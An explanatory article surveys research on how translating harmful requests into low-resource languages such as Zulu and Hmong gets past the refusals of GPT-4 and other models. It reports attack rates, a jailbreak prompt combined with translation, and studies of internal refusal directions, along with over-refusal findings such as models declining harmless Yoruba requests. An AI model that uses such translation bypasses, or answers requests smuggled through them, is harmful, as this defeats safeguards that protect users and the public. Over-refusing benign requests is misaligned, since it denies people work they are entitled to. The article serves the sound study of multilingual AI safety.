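# Why AI refusals fail in low-resource languages: attack technique or coverage gap

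## Before October 2023: refusal training and low-resource languages

A refusal is a reply in which a chatbot declines a request or redirects it safely. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the large language models behind their chatbots to refuse requests for help with acts such as violent crime or fraud. In October 2023 several research groups reported that requests a model refused in English often got an answer in languages such as Zulu or Bengali. Researchers call these languages low-resource because there is little digital text in them to train on, however many people speak them.

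That finding can be read as a jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. In this kind of jailbreak, called a translation bypass, an English speaker runs a harmful request through translation software and gets an answer the model would have withheld in English. The finding can also be read as a coverage gap, in which people who already speak Zulu or Bengali, and aren't trying to get around anything, have weaker protection because safety training, filters and tests did not include their language. Both readings depend on how a model comes to refuse requests and which language its makers were working in at each step.

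### How a chatbot learns to refuse

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual way to train a language model. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its knowledge and its languages. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples meant to shape its behaviour.

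English dominated pretraining data. Developers seldom publish the mix of languages, but *MEXA* (2024) notes an exception in Meta's Llama 2, whose pretraining data was 89.70% English and 0.07% Ukrainian. *All Languages Matter* (2023) puts English at 92.65% for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model it uses as a stand-in for ChatGPT, whose mix is not public. Bengali's share was below 0.01%. The web itself is less lopsided, with English accounting for nearly half of web addresses, according to Daniel Gerszon Mahler in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). Outsiders still mostly have to guess at the mix in newer models. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the mix for several downloadable models from the languages of 100,000 text samples generated by each, and checked the method against Llama 2's published figures.

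For fine-tuning, the best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and first trained a language model to imitate example answers to some 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any answer. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the odds that a contractor would prefer A are e^(r(A) − r(B)) to 1, so a lead of two points means odds of about 7 to 1. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for straying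 too far from the version trained by imitation. Training on human ratings in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

InstructGPT mostly followed instructions, even when that could lead to harm, because the contractors who produced its training data were told to prioritize helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues left refusals for later work. But the same training method can teach a model to refuse if raters favor refusals. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to elicit harmful replies from a model and marked the more harmful of the replies offered, which gave the trainers examples of what the model should avoid. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the model itself for part of the grading. GPT-4 classified each answer using a written rubric, for instance as a proper refusal, an evasive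 one, disallowed content or a safe answer. The training rewarded refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

Nearly all the InstructGPT data was English. An automatic language detector classified about 96% of roughly 110,000 items as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99% or higher, since the detector made mistakes. If so, about a thousand items were in other languages. The detector found 36 other languages, including Esperanto and Tibetan, but neither Hindi nor Bengali. The contractors were mostly English speakers, and they sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they could not read. A reward model trained on so few comparisons outside English is extrapolating when it scores an answer in Swahili.

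Developers usually add two more layers of safety around the trained model. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a model to find failures that the developer can then train against. More than 50 experts red-teamed GPT-4, and OpenAI noted that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain. The second layer is a guard model, a separate classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs. This layer leaned toward large languages in general. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) pointed out that existing benchmarks for detecting toxic text covered languages such as English, Arabic, Italian and Chinese.

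OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 report that it had designed, built and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from a US-centric point of view, and that most of its pretraining and alignment data was in English (quoted in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, 2024). *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) still describes safety training as largely English-centric.

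### What "low-resource" measures

Most models learn largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a language's share of that archive roughly indicates how much text in that language a model was trained on. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, used this share to define three resource tiers. A language is high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource if it makes up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%.

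These thresholds don't account for how many people speak a language. Bengali falls in the low tier, although Deng and colleagues give it 285 million native speakers and Mustafa and Wu about 230 million. Its tier also depends on the classification used. Yong and colleagues, writing in the same month as Deng and colleagues, placed Bengali in the middle tier. They used a 2020 taxonomy that sorts languages by how much raw text and labeled data (text that people have annotated for training or testing) exists for them. In that taxonomy, Bengali is a language with a strong web presence. Other widely spoken languages also move up a tier.

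| Language | Deng and colleagues: share of Common Crawl | Yong and colleagues: raw and labeled data |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | low | medium |
| Hindi | medium | high |
| Arabic | medium | high |
| Thai | medium | medium |
| Ukrainian | medium | medium |
| Italian | high | high |

Both schemes are valid, but the two papers' averages over "low-resource languages" cover different kinds of languages. Deng and colleagues' low-resource tier includes several South Asian languages with very large numbers of speakers. Yong and colleagues tested Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani as their low-resource languages, and give a total of around 1.2 billion speakers for all languages that meet their definition.

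A language's tier is also only a proxy for how much of it a particular model was trained on. Chinese is high-resource under either scheme, but according to *All Languages Matter*, it made up 0.10% of GPT-3's training data and 0.13% of Llama 2's. French's share of GPT-3's data was eighteen times as large. Being well represented does not guarantee equal performance either. Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl, but *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* reports a gap of about 10 points between Russian and English in its tests.

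Mustafa and Wu argue that "low-resource" conflates several kinds of scarcity. A language can lack training text, tests, or the institutions and annotators that would produce either. Bengali is short of text by the Common Crawl measure but had its own safety benchmarks by 2026, while safety testing still largely omitted Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in their survey, 7 focus mainly on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general-ability benchmarks they examined. So the shortage of safety tests cannot come only from a shortage of people able to write tests in these languages.

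### Counting refusals

An invented example shows the usual measures. A tester sends a chatbot 100 harmful requests in one language. The chatbot refuses 80, gives harmful answers to 12, and gives incoherent or irrelevant replies to the other 8. The refusal rate is 80%. The unsafe rate, which some papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, here 12%. The tester then asks 100 harmless questions and the chatbot declines 5, so the over-refusal rate is 5%.

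Over-refusal rates have to appear alongside the other figures because a chatbot that declined everything would have an unsafe rate of zero. As an example of over-refusal, an early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, and OpenAI trained the later version to answer.

The 8 useless replies matter because a model that barely knows a language can have a low unsafe rate simply because much of what it writes is nonsense. A reader who sees only that rate will mistake incompetence for safety. Deng and colleagues therefore label such replies "invalid", and Yong and colleagues label them "unclear". Yong and colleagues count it as a refusal when a model replies that it does not understand the language. Deng and colleagues have no separate label for refusals and count any relevant, coherent reply that contains nothing harmful as safe, whether or not the model declined.

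Some studies also give a combined rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer in at least one of several languages. Suppose the chatbot answers 12 of the 100 requests harmfully in one language and 10 in another, and 4 of those requests are the same in both. The combined rate is 18%, higher than the rate in either language. This rate is useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying languages, but it is of little use for predicting what happens to a person who speaks only one of them.

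### What people expected

In *Jailbroken* (July 2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used the term "mismatched generalization" for a gap that narrow safety training can leave. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs and follow the instructions in them even though its refusal training does not extend to them. Deng and colleagues later applied the same idea to languages, arguing that models acquire their multilingual ability in pretraining and that safety training does not properly regulate it.

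A mismatch requires a model to be good enough at a language to be useful and yet fail to refuse in it. Before October 2023, this combination seemed unlikely. People commonly expected refusals learned in English to carry over to languages the model knew well, and expected the model to be too weak to do much harm in those it knew badly.

There was little evidence that safety training carried over between languages. Wei and colleagues wrote only that it "is claimed to generalize across languages", and one of the two papers they cited was the InstructGPT paper. In that paper, Ouyang and colleagues showed that the model could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog when asked in French, while plain GPT-3 just produced more story prompts. They found this promising because French was so rare in the fine-tuning data, and suggested that alignment might in some cases extend to inputs that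 nobody had supervised. They also said that they had picked the prompts to illustrate the point, had not measured the behaviour, and often saw the model reply in English. The frog story is evidence that instruction-following carries over to another language, but not that refusal does. There is a mismatch if instruction-following carries over and refusal does not.

The belief that models were too weak had better evidence, at least for some languages. *ChatGPT MT* (2023) compared ChatGPT with dedicated translation systems, using a score that measures overlap with a reference translation. In Indonesian, ChatGPT scored 48.8, close to the 49.2 of Meta's open translation model NLLB. In Hausa, it scored 6.2 against NLLB's 31.4. In Guarani, it scored 0.7 against NLLB's 16.4, so it was not going to write usable instructions in that language.

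But in the same table GPT-4 scored 15.7 in Hausa, more than double ChatGPT's score, and other GPT-4 results were stronger evidence against the idea of weakness. OpenAI had machine-translated a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects into 26 languages. In 24 of them, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 beat the best English score of any earlier model. According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, GPT-4 got 78.5% in Swahili and 85.5% in English. OpenAI published these results in March 2023, seven months before the first experiments with translated requests. A multiple-choice exam tests understanding and not writing, so GPT-4 could still have written clumsy Swahili. But a model that can pass an exam in a language can presumably understand a harmful request in it. Yong and colleagues concluded from their own results that researchers had underestimated what models could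 do in low-resource languages.

Models have kept getting better at low-resource languages. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba in which the newer model narrowed the gap with English but did not close it. These gains help the people who speak the languages, but they also remove whatever accidental protection came from a model's poor command of a language, so safety depends more on whether its refusals carry over.

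## October 2023: translated requests get past GPT-4's refusals

In October 2023 two teams tested whether GPT-4 would refuse harmful requests in languages other than English. Yong and colleagues, at Brown University, translated the requests with software, as an English-speaking attacker might. Deng and colleagues, at Alibaba and universities in Singapore and Hong Kong, focused more on people who write to a chatbot in their own language, and had native speakers do the translating. Both teams used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results are easier to compare.

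### Twelve languages and a translation tool

Yong and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of 520 short harmful instructions in English that other researchers had built to test jailbreaks. They translated each instruction into twelve languages with Google Translate, choosing four languages from each resource tier. They sent the translations to GPT-4, set to minimize randomness, and translated the replies back into English. Human annotators labeled each reply as harmful, a refusal or unclear. A reply counted as harmful if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one step toward it.

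| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (untranslated) | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |

GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 5 of the 520 requests in English and to 276 in Zulu. It gave a harmful answer to 411 of the requests (79%) in at least one of the four low-resource languages.

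GPT-4 gave fewer harmful replies in Hmong than in Zulu, but it refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests. About two thirds of its Hmong and Guarani replies were unclear. Sometimes it repeated phrases until the text made no sense, or mistook a request for a computer script for one about a theatre script. Often it only named the language or translated the request into English. Excluding unclear replies, 86% of the Hmong replies were harmful, against 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani. These percentages are rough, because the requests GPT-4 could follow in Hmong may not be typical of the whole set. Still, they suggest that GPT-4's poor Hmong prevented more harm than its refusals did.

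GPT-4 did much better in the other eight languages. The highest unsafe rates were 13% in Bengali and 10% in Thai, which Yong and colleagues class as medium-resource. The rate in Italian was 0.58%, lower than in English. The combined rates were 22% for the medium tier and 11% for the high tier.

Yong and colleagues also tried four known jailbreaks on the same requests. The most successful, a widely shared English prompt, had an unsafe rate of 56%, and the other three had rates between 0.2% and 12%. The researchers concluded that translation was on par with the best jailbreaks or even better. "On par" is fair, since Zulu alone came within three points of the English prompt, but "better" depends on the 79% rate, which allows four attempts at each request instead of one. The researchers acknowledged that OpenAI might already have protected GPT-4 against some of the weaker jailbreaks, which would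 make translation look stronger.

They also noticed that answers to the English prompt were more detailed than the translated ones, and guessed that this was because GPT-4 writes better in English. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent.

### MultiJail and its two scenarios

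In a pilot, Deng and colleagues machine-translated 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report into 30 languages and sent them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. The rates are high, but OpenAI's prompts were designed to get past safety measures, and there were only 15 of them.

For the main study, they added 300 requests, each the opening sentence of a conversation in a public Anthropic red-teaming dataset. Native speakers translated all 315 requests into nine languages: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese from the high tier, Arabic, Korean and Thai from the medium tier, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese from the low tier. Other native speakers checked a sample of the translations, with a target pass rate of over 97%. The resulting test set, MultiJail, which researchers still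 use, contains 3,150 requests, including the English originals.

Deng and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT and GPT-4 in two scenarios. In the "unintentional" scenario, the model received only the translated request, as it might from an ordinary user writing in their own language. In the "intentional" scenario, the researchers added a well-known English jailbreak to the translated request, as a determined attacker might. The same prompt had been the most successful English jailbreak in Yong and colleagues' comparison.

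The table gives unsafe rates.

| Language of request | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, jailbreak added | ChatGPT, plain | ChatGPT, jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95% | 28.25% | 0.63% | 72.06% |
| High-resource | 3.60% | 40.21% | 4.34% | 81.90% |
| Medium-resource | 4.13% | 37.14% | 11.32% | 81.48% |
| Low-resource | 10.16% | 44.76% | 14.92% | 79.37% |

With plain requests, both models were about three times as likely to give a harmful answer in a low-resource language as in a high-resource one. GPT-4's low-resource rate was more than ten times its English rate. Adding the jailbreak raised every rate and made the language tier matter much less. GPT-4's rate was only about a tenth higher in the low tier than in the high tier, and ChatGPT's was slightly lower. Deng and colleagues suggested that the jailbreak influences the model's decision so strongly that the language makes little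 difference. However, English was the safest language for GPT-4, and only Javanese (71.43%) had a lower rate than English for ChatGPT, so translating a request with the jailbreak usually raised the rate of harmful answers further.

Unsafe rates vary a lot between languages in the same tier. ChatGPT had the same plain unsafe rate, 7.94%, in Vietnamese (high tier) and Swahili (low tier), while its rate in Thai (medium tier) was 18.10%. Bengali, at 28.25%, accounts for most of ChatGPT's low-tier average. Without it, that average would be about 8%, below the medium tier's. GPT-4's low-tier average also drops without Bengali, to about 9%, but that is still more than twice its medium-tier average.

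Deng and colleagues also tested three smaller, downloadable models, and the results for one of them, SeaLLM-v2, offer some support for the coverage-gap reading. SeaLLM-v2 had extra training, including fine-tuning, in Southeast Asian languages. Its unsafe rates were 2.86% in Vietnamese, 4.44% in Thai and 6.03% in Javanese, all lower than GPT-4's. In Bengali and Swahili, which the extra training did not cover, the rates were 26% and 30%, and most of its other replies were invalid. The comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training, because SeaLLM-v2 was also trained on more ordinary text in the languages where it did well. Deng and colleagues later fine-tuned ChatGPT on multilingual safety examples that ChatGPT had generated itself, a method they called Self-Defence.

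### Why one study found 35% and the other 10%

The average unsafe rate for plain requests to GPT-4 in low-resource languages was 35% in one study and 10% in the other. The teams used different requests, translators and graders, any of which could explain the difference. But the results are close for the five languages besides English that appear in both studies.

| Language | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
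|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |

Thai differs by about five points and the rest by two or less, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of languages. GPT-4's refusals failed far more often in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani than in any language Deng and colleagues tested. Deng and colleagues' low tier averaged 10.16%, which is much closer to Yong and colleagues' medium tier, which averaged 8.3% and included Bengali, than to their low tier.

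Grading and translation seem to have mattered less, though neither was perfect. Deng and colleagues machine-translated the replies into English and had GPT-4 grade them, because human grading is expensive and subjective. In the pilot, GPT-4's grades agreed well with human graders' grades, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). However, that check used ChatGPT's replies, and in the main study GPT-4 also graded its own. They conceded that translating the replies could add noise, but thought a grader could recognize a harmful answer even in a mediocre translation.

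They repeated the plain test on ChatGPT with machine translations instead of human ones, and the average unsafe rate was 11.15% rather than 10.19%. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the language. The small difference also makes it more plausible that Yong and colleagues' results with machine-translated requests are some evidence about requests written by native speakers, although nobody ran this check in Zulu or Hmong, where machine translation is likely to be worse.

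A third study from the same month, *All Languages Matter*, tested four models, none of them GPT-4, and found all four less safe in other languages than in English. The three worst languages were Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. Japanese is in Deng and colleagues' high tier, so a language can have plenty of text on the web and still get weaker protection.

### One language or all of them

The choice between a single-language rate and a combined rate matters even more than the choice of languages. For a person who speaks only one of the four low-resource languages in Yong and colleagues' study, the average rate is

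(53.08 + 43.08 + 28.85 + 15.96) / 4 = 35.2%.

An English speaker with translation software can try a request in all four languages, and at least one version gets past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time. For someone limited to one of these languages, the highest rate is 53%, in Zulu.

The 35% is a rate per harmful request, not per conversation, and most people rarely ask for anything on the AdvBench list. It also weights each language equally, although Zulu has far more speakers than Scots Gaelic.

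How much an attacker gains from extra languages depends on whether the same requests succeed in all of them. Suppose that success in one language had no bearing on success in another. The chance that a request fails in all four would then be

0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840 = 0.16,

which gives a combined rate of 84%. At the other extreme, if every request that worked in the other three languages also worked in Zulu, the extra languages would add nothing and the combined rate would be 53%. The observed 79% is much closer to the first case. Which requests got through varied a good deal from one language to the next.

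Deng and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale when they sent GPT-4 plain requests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 40 of the 315 requests in Bengali, 20 in Swahili and 36 in Javanese, an average of 32 per language, or 10.16%. Because some requests succeeded in more than one language, the 96 harmful answers came from 72 different requests, or 22.86% of the 315.

| Languages, plain requests to GPT-4 | Average of single languages | Highest single language | Combined rate | Combined rate if independent |
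|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues, four low-resource | 35.2% | 53.1% | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| Yong and colleagues, four medium-resource | 8.3% | 13.3% | 21.9% | 29.5% |
| Deng and colleagues, three low-resource | 10.2% | 12.7% | 22.9% | 27.6% |

In all three rows, the combined rate is two to three times the single-language average, so it overstates native speakers' exposure by the same factor.

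By coincidence, Deng and colleagues report almost the same rate for GPT-4 as Yong and colleagues (79.05% against 79.04%). Deng and colleagues' figure is the combined rate over all nine languages when the English jailbreak was added to the requests. For plain requests in the same languages, the combined rate was 27.30%.

### What the papers claimed about speakers and attackers

Both papers raised both concerns. Yong and colleagues argued that the neglect of low-resource languages used to mainly affect their speakers, who got worse technology, but had become a safety risk for everyone who uses these models. They said that the languages' speakers, about 1.2 billion people, can use chatbots with only limited safety filters, and that speakers of English and other high-resource languages can get past the safeguards with public translation tools for two cents per thousand characters.

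Their experiment was mostly about the second group. It used machine translation in both directions, as an outsider would. The headline figure of 79% combines attempts in four languages, which the abstract doesn't mention. Individually, those languages had unsafe rates from 16% to 53%. The 1.2 billion figure also covers many more languages than the four they tested. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing, and argued that disclosure was justified because the method was so simple that bad actors would find it anyway.

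In a February 2024 plain-language summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Yong and colleagues wrote that translation into low-resource languages had worked most often for requests about terrorism, financial manipulation and misinformation. Deng and colleagues' paper opens with a different kind of example, a question about hiding self-harm, which ChatGPT handled safely in English and Chinese but tended to answer unsafely in Thai and Swahili. The person in danger there is the one asking, who may not know that an English speaker would have got a better reply.

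Deng and colleagues put more weight on speakers throughout. They concluded that people who speak low-resource languages are about three times as likely to come across harmful content by accident, and singled out Bengali because it has so many native speakers. That conclusion goes somewhat further than their data. Most of the requests in the "unintentional" scenario came from people deliberately trying to make an English-language model misbehave, so the scenario shows how a model responds when a Bengali speaker makes a harmful request, not how often Bengali speakers would make one. They were just as direct about attackers, calling translation a simple and affordable method and a tangible threat.

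Both teams asked for safety work in more languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field still centred on English, with a growing gap between English and other languages.

The models have changed more. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 newer models and found average unsafe rates of 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Both averages are far above GPT-4's plain rates from 2023, but they mix leading commercial models with small downloadable ones, so they don't show that chatbots in general have become less safe. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the low-resource rate was 0.2 percentage points lower than the high-resource rate.

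Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, likewise found that translation alone now rarely works. They machine-translated MultiJail requests into four African languages, kept the 47 with the best translations and sent them to seven commercial models. Only one model had an unsafe rate above 10% in any language. They cite ChatGPT's 83.49% rate in Swahili in 2023 as evidence of progress, but that figure comes from Deng and colleagues' intentional scenario, which added the English jailbreak to the requests. Without the jailbreak, the rate was 7.94%, lower than the 13.0% for the worst model in Swahili in the 2026 test. The Zulu results are better evidence of progress. GPT-4 answered 53% of Yong and colleagues' Zulu requests harmfully in 2023, while no model in Marx and Dunaiski's test went above 17.4%, though the requests were different.

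## From 2024: why refusals weaken in some languages

The 2023 experiments showed that GPT-4 refused less in some languages, but not why. The obvious candidate was Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalization, in which models learn many languages in pretraining but then learn to refuse mostly in English. In January 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins and two other American universities reported that repeating the safety training in other languages widened the gap in a small open model. If mismatched generalization were the whole explanation, that training should have closed the gap.

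### Safety training in ten languages

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) first tested GPT-4. They machine-translated AdvBench requests into high- and low-resource languages and had GPT-4 grade the replies as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. Their "harmful rate" excludes irrelevant replies from the total, so it is higher than an unsafe rate. They also reported a "following rate", the share of replies that were relevant.

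In the high-resource languages, GPT-4's harmful rate was 2% or less and almost every reply was relevant. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate ranged from 25% to 38% and the following rate from 65% to 82%. The paper's introduction gives the low-resource figures as 35% and 80%, but the results for individual languages average 30% and 74%. The unsafe rate across all requests is about 22%, which is between the low-resource averages of Yong and colleagues (35%) and Deng and colleagues (10%).

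To see which stage of training produced the gap, the team used Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is available both with and without safety training. They translated Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, in equal amounts, and used it to train the version without safety training in two ways. The first taught the model to imitate good answers, and the second added RLHF, with a reward model trained on the translated comparisons.

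| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Trained to imitate good answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| RLHF added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers in every language, at nearly the same rate in high- and low-resource ones. All three kinds of training reduced harm more in the high-resource languages. (The paper's printed reductions for those languages are each three points too large, apparently because the team subtracted from the low-resource starting rate.) RLHF did worst because its reward model was less accurate in low-resource languages. When picking the better of two answers, the reward model was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4%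 in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

Shen and colleagues argued that pretraining was the bottleneck. Each language had the same amount of safety data, so they ruled out a shortage of safety examples and concluded that the model knew too little of the low-resource languages to learn from the examples it got. This reasoning is inconclusive because equal amounts of machine-translated text can differ in quality. Their direct test also gave weak support. When they repeated the imitation training on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both tiers, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points.

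Llama 2 also handled these languages poorly. Even Meta's chat version gave relevant replies to only 37% of the low-resource requests, against 91% of the high-resource ones. GPT-4 gave relevant replies to 74% of the low-resource requests, so a model can understand most requests in a language and still refuse too few of them.

### Two failures that look the same from outside

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized it and failed to act on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, pointed out that both failures produce the same reply, so counting refusals doesn't show which one occurred. The remedies differ, because a model that can't distinguish harmful from harmless requests in Swahili has to learn more, while one that can may only need adjusting.

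A model passes a request through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token (a word or piece of a word) has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers. Here, "recognizing" harm means only that these activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers look for that difference by computing a harmfulness direction.

They first feed the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the activation of the last token at one chosen layer. Then they average each set, which gives a harmful mean μ_H and a harmless mean μ_N. The direction is the difference between the two, scaled to length 1:

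v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a harmless mean of (1, 1) and a harmful mean of (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

Researchers score a new request by projecting its activation h onto the direction v. They multiply the matching numbers in h and v and add the results, which gives the score s = h · v. A request with activation (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0. The harmless mean scores 1.4 and the harmful mean 6.4, so this request looks more harmful than harmless.

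AUC (area under the curve) is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the two sets. It is the chance that a randomly picked harmful request scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in a language dropped by three points, that language's AUC would stay the same, but a model that refuses only above a fixed score would refuse less often.

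An invented example with five harmless and five harmful requests shows the effect. The model refuses any request that scores above 5.5.

| Language | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| Low-resource | 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.92 | 2 of 5 |

In the low-resource language, the harmful request still scores higher than the harmless one in 23 of the 25 possible pairs, yet the model fails to refuse three of the five harmful requests. With a threshold of 3.5, it would refuse four of them and still refuse no harmless requests. Real models have no single built-in threshold, but they become more likely to refuse as the score rises.

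### The case that models fail to recognize harm

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared such directions across 14 languages in several open models. They used essentially the recipe above but called the result a refusal direction, because changing it changes how often a model refuses. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel. Interfering with the English direction weakened refusals in the other languages too, and interfering with the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect. Adding the English direction strengthened refusals. Google's Gemma 2 then answered no harmful requests in most languages, and the share it answered in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%.

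So each model seemed to use the same refusal mechanism across languages. Wang and colleagues concluded that a key factor in cross-lingual jailbreaks was poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in the activations that feed this mechanism. In English, the two kinds of request formed distinct groups. In other languages the groups lay closer together, and the harmful requests that the models answered fell between them.

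Their measurements only partly support that conclusion. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when groups are compact and far apart. In Llama 3.1 it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. Yet Llama answered 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, the reverse of what would be expected if separation determined refusals. Wang and colleagues explained the Yoruba score by the compactness of its harmful group, which can raise the score even when the groups are poorly separated. If they are right, the score is a doubtful guide to when refusals fail. Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language they tested, and they cautioned that their findings might not extend to languages with extremely little data.

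### The case that models recognize harm and fail to act

In June 2026 Aziz and colleagues, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, extended the same test set to 23 languages. They grouped the languages by the Common Crawl thresholds that Deng and colleagues had used, and six were low-resource. They gave three open models 572 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones in each language, then used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests.

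| Resource tier | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Medium | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| Low | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |

The refusal rate for harmless requests, by contrast, rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource languages. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful.

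The models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally. Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score requests in the others. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even in the worst cases, including several where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, as in the invented example, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. When the researchers artificially added the direction, the models refused more, though low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones.

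A high AUC doesn't prove that the model recognizes harm, because the harmful and harmless requests also differ in subject. The harmful ones came from sets such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so a direction that only detected talk of weapons or hacking would separate them quite well. The experiments with added signal don't settle this. They show that a push along the direction produces refusals, but not that the model had judged the request harmful.

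The paper's title also overstates its results. Aziz and colleagues built a correction that detects harmful requests from the model's activations and strengthens the harmfulness signal, adjusted with 64 examples in each low-resource language. Some harmful requests still got through, for reasons that differed between models. In Gemma, the detector had classified 94% of these requests as harmless, so a better threshold might have caught them. In Qwen, the detector had caught 68% of them, but the model answered anyway, despite the added signal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two kinds. The paper concludes more cautiously that a complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many of the failures, so the information could still be present but poor.

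### Four African languages with little of the English signal

Two months later, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reported bleaker results for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a test set, LoDNA, from an English collection of questions that a chatbot should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then wrote localized versions with the wording and references people in their communities would use.

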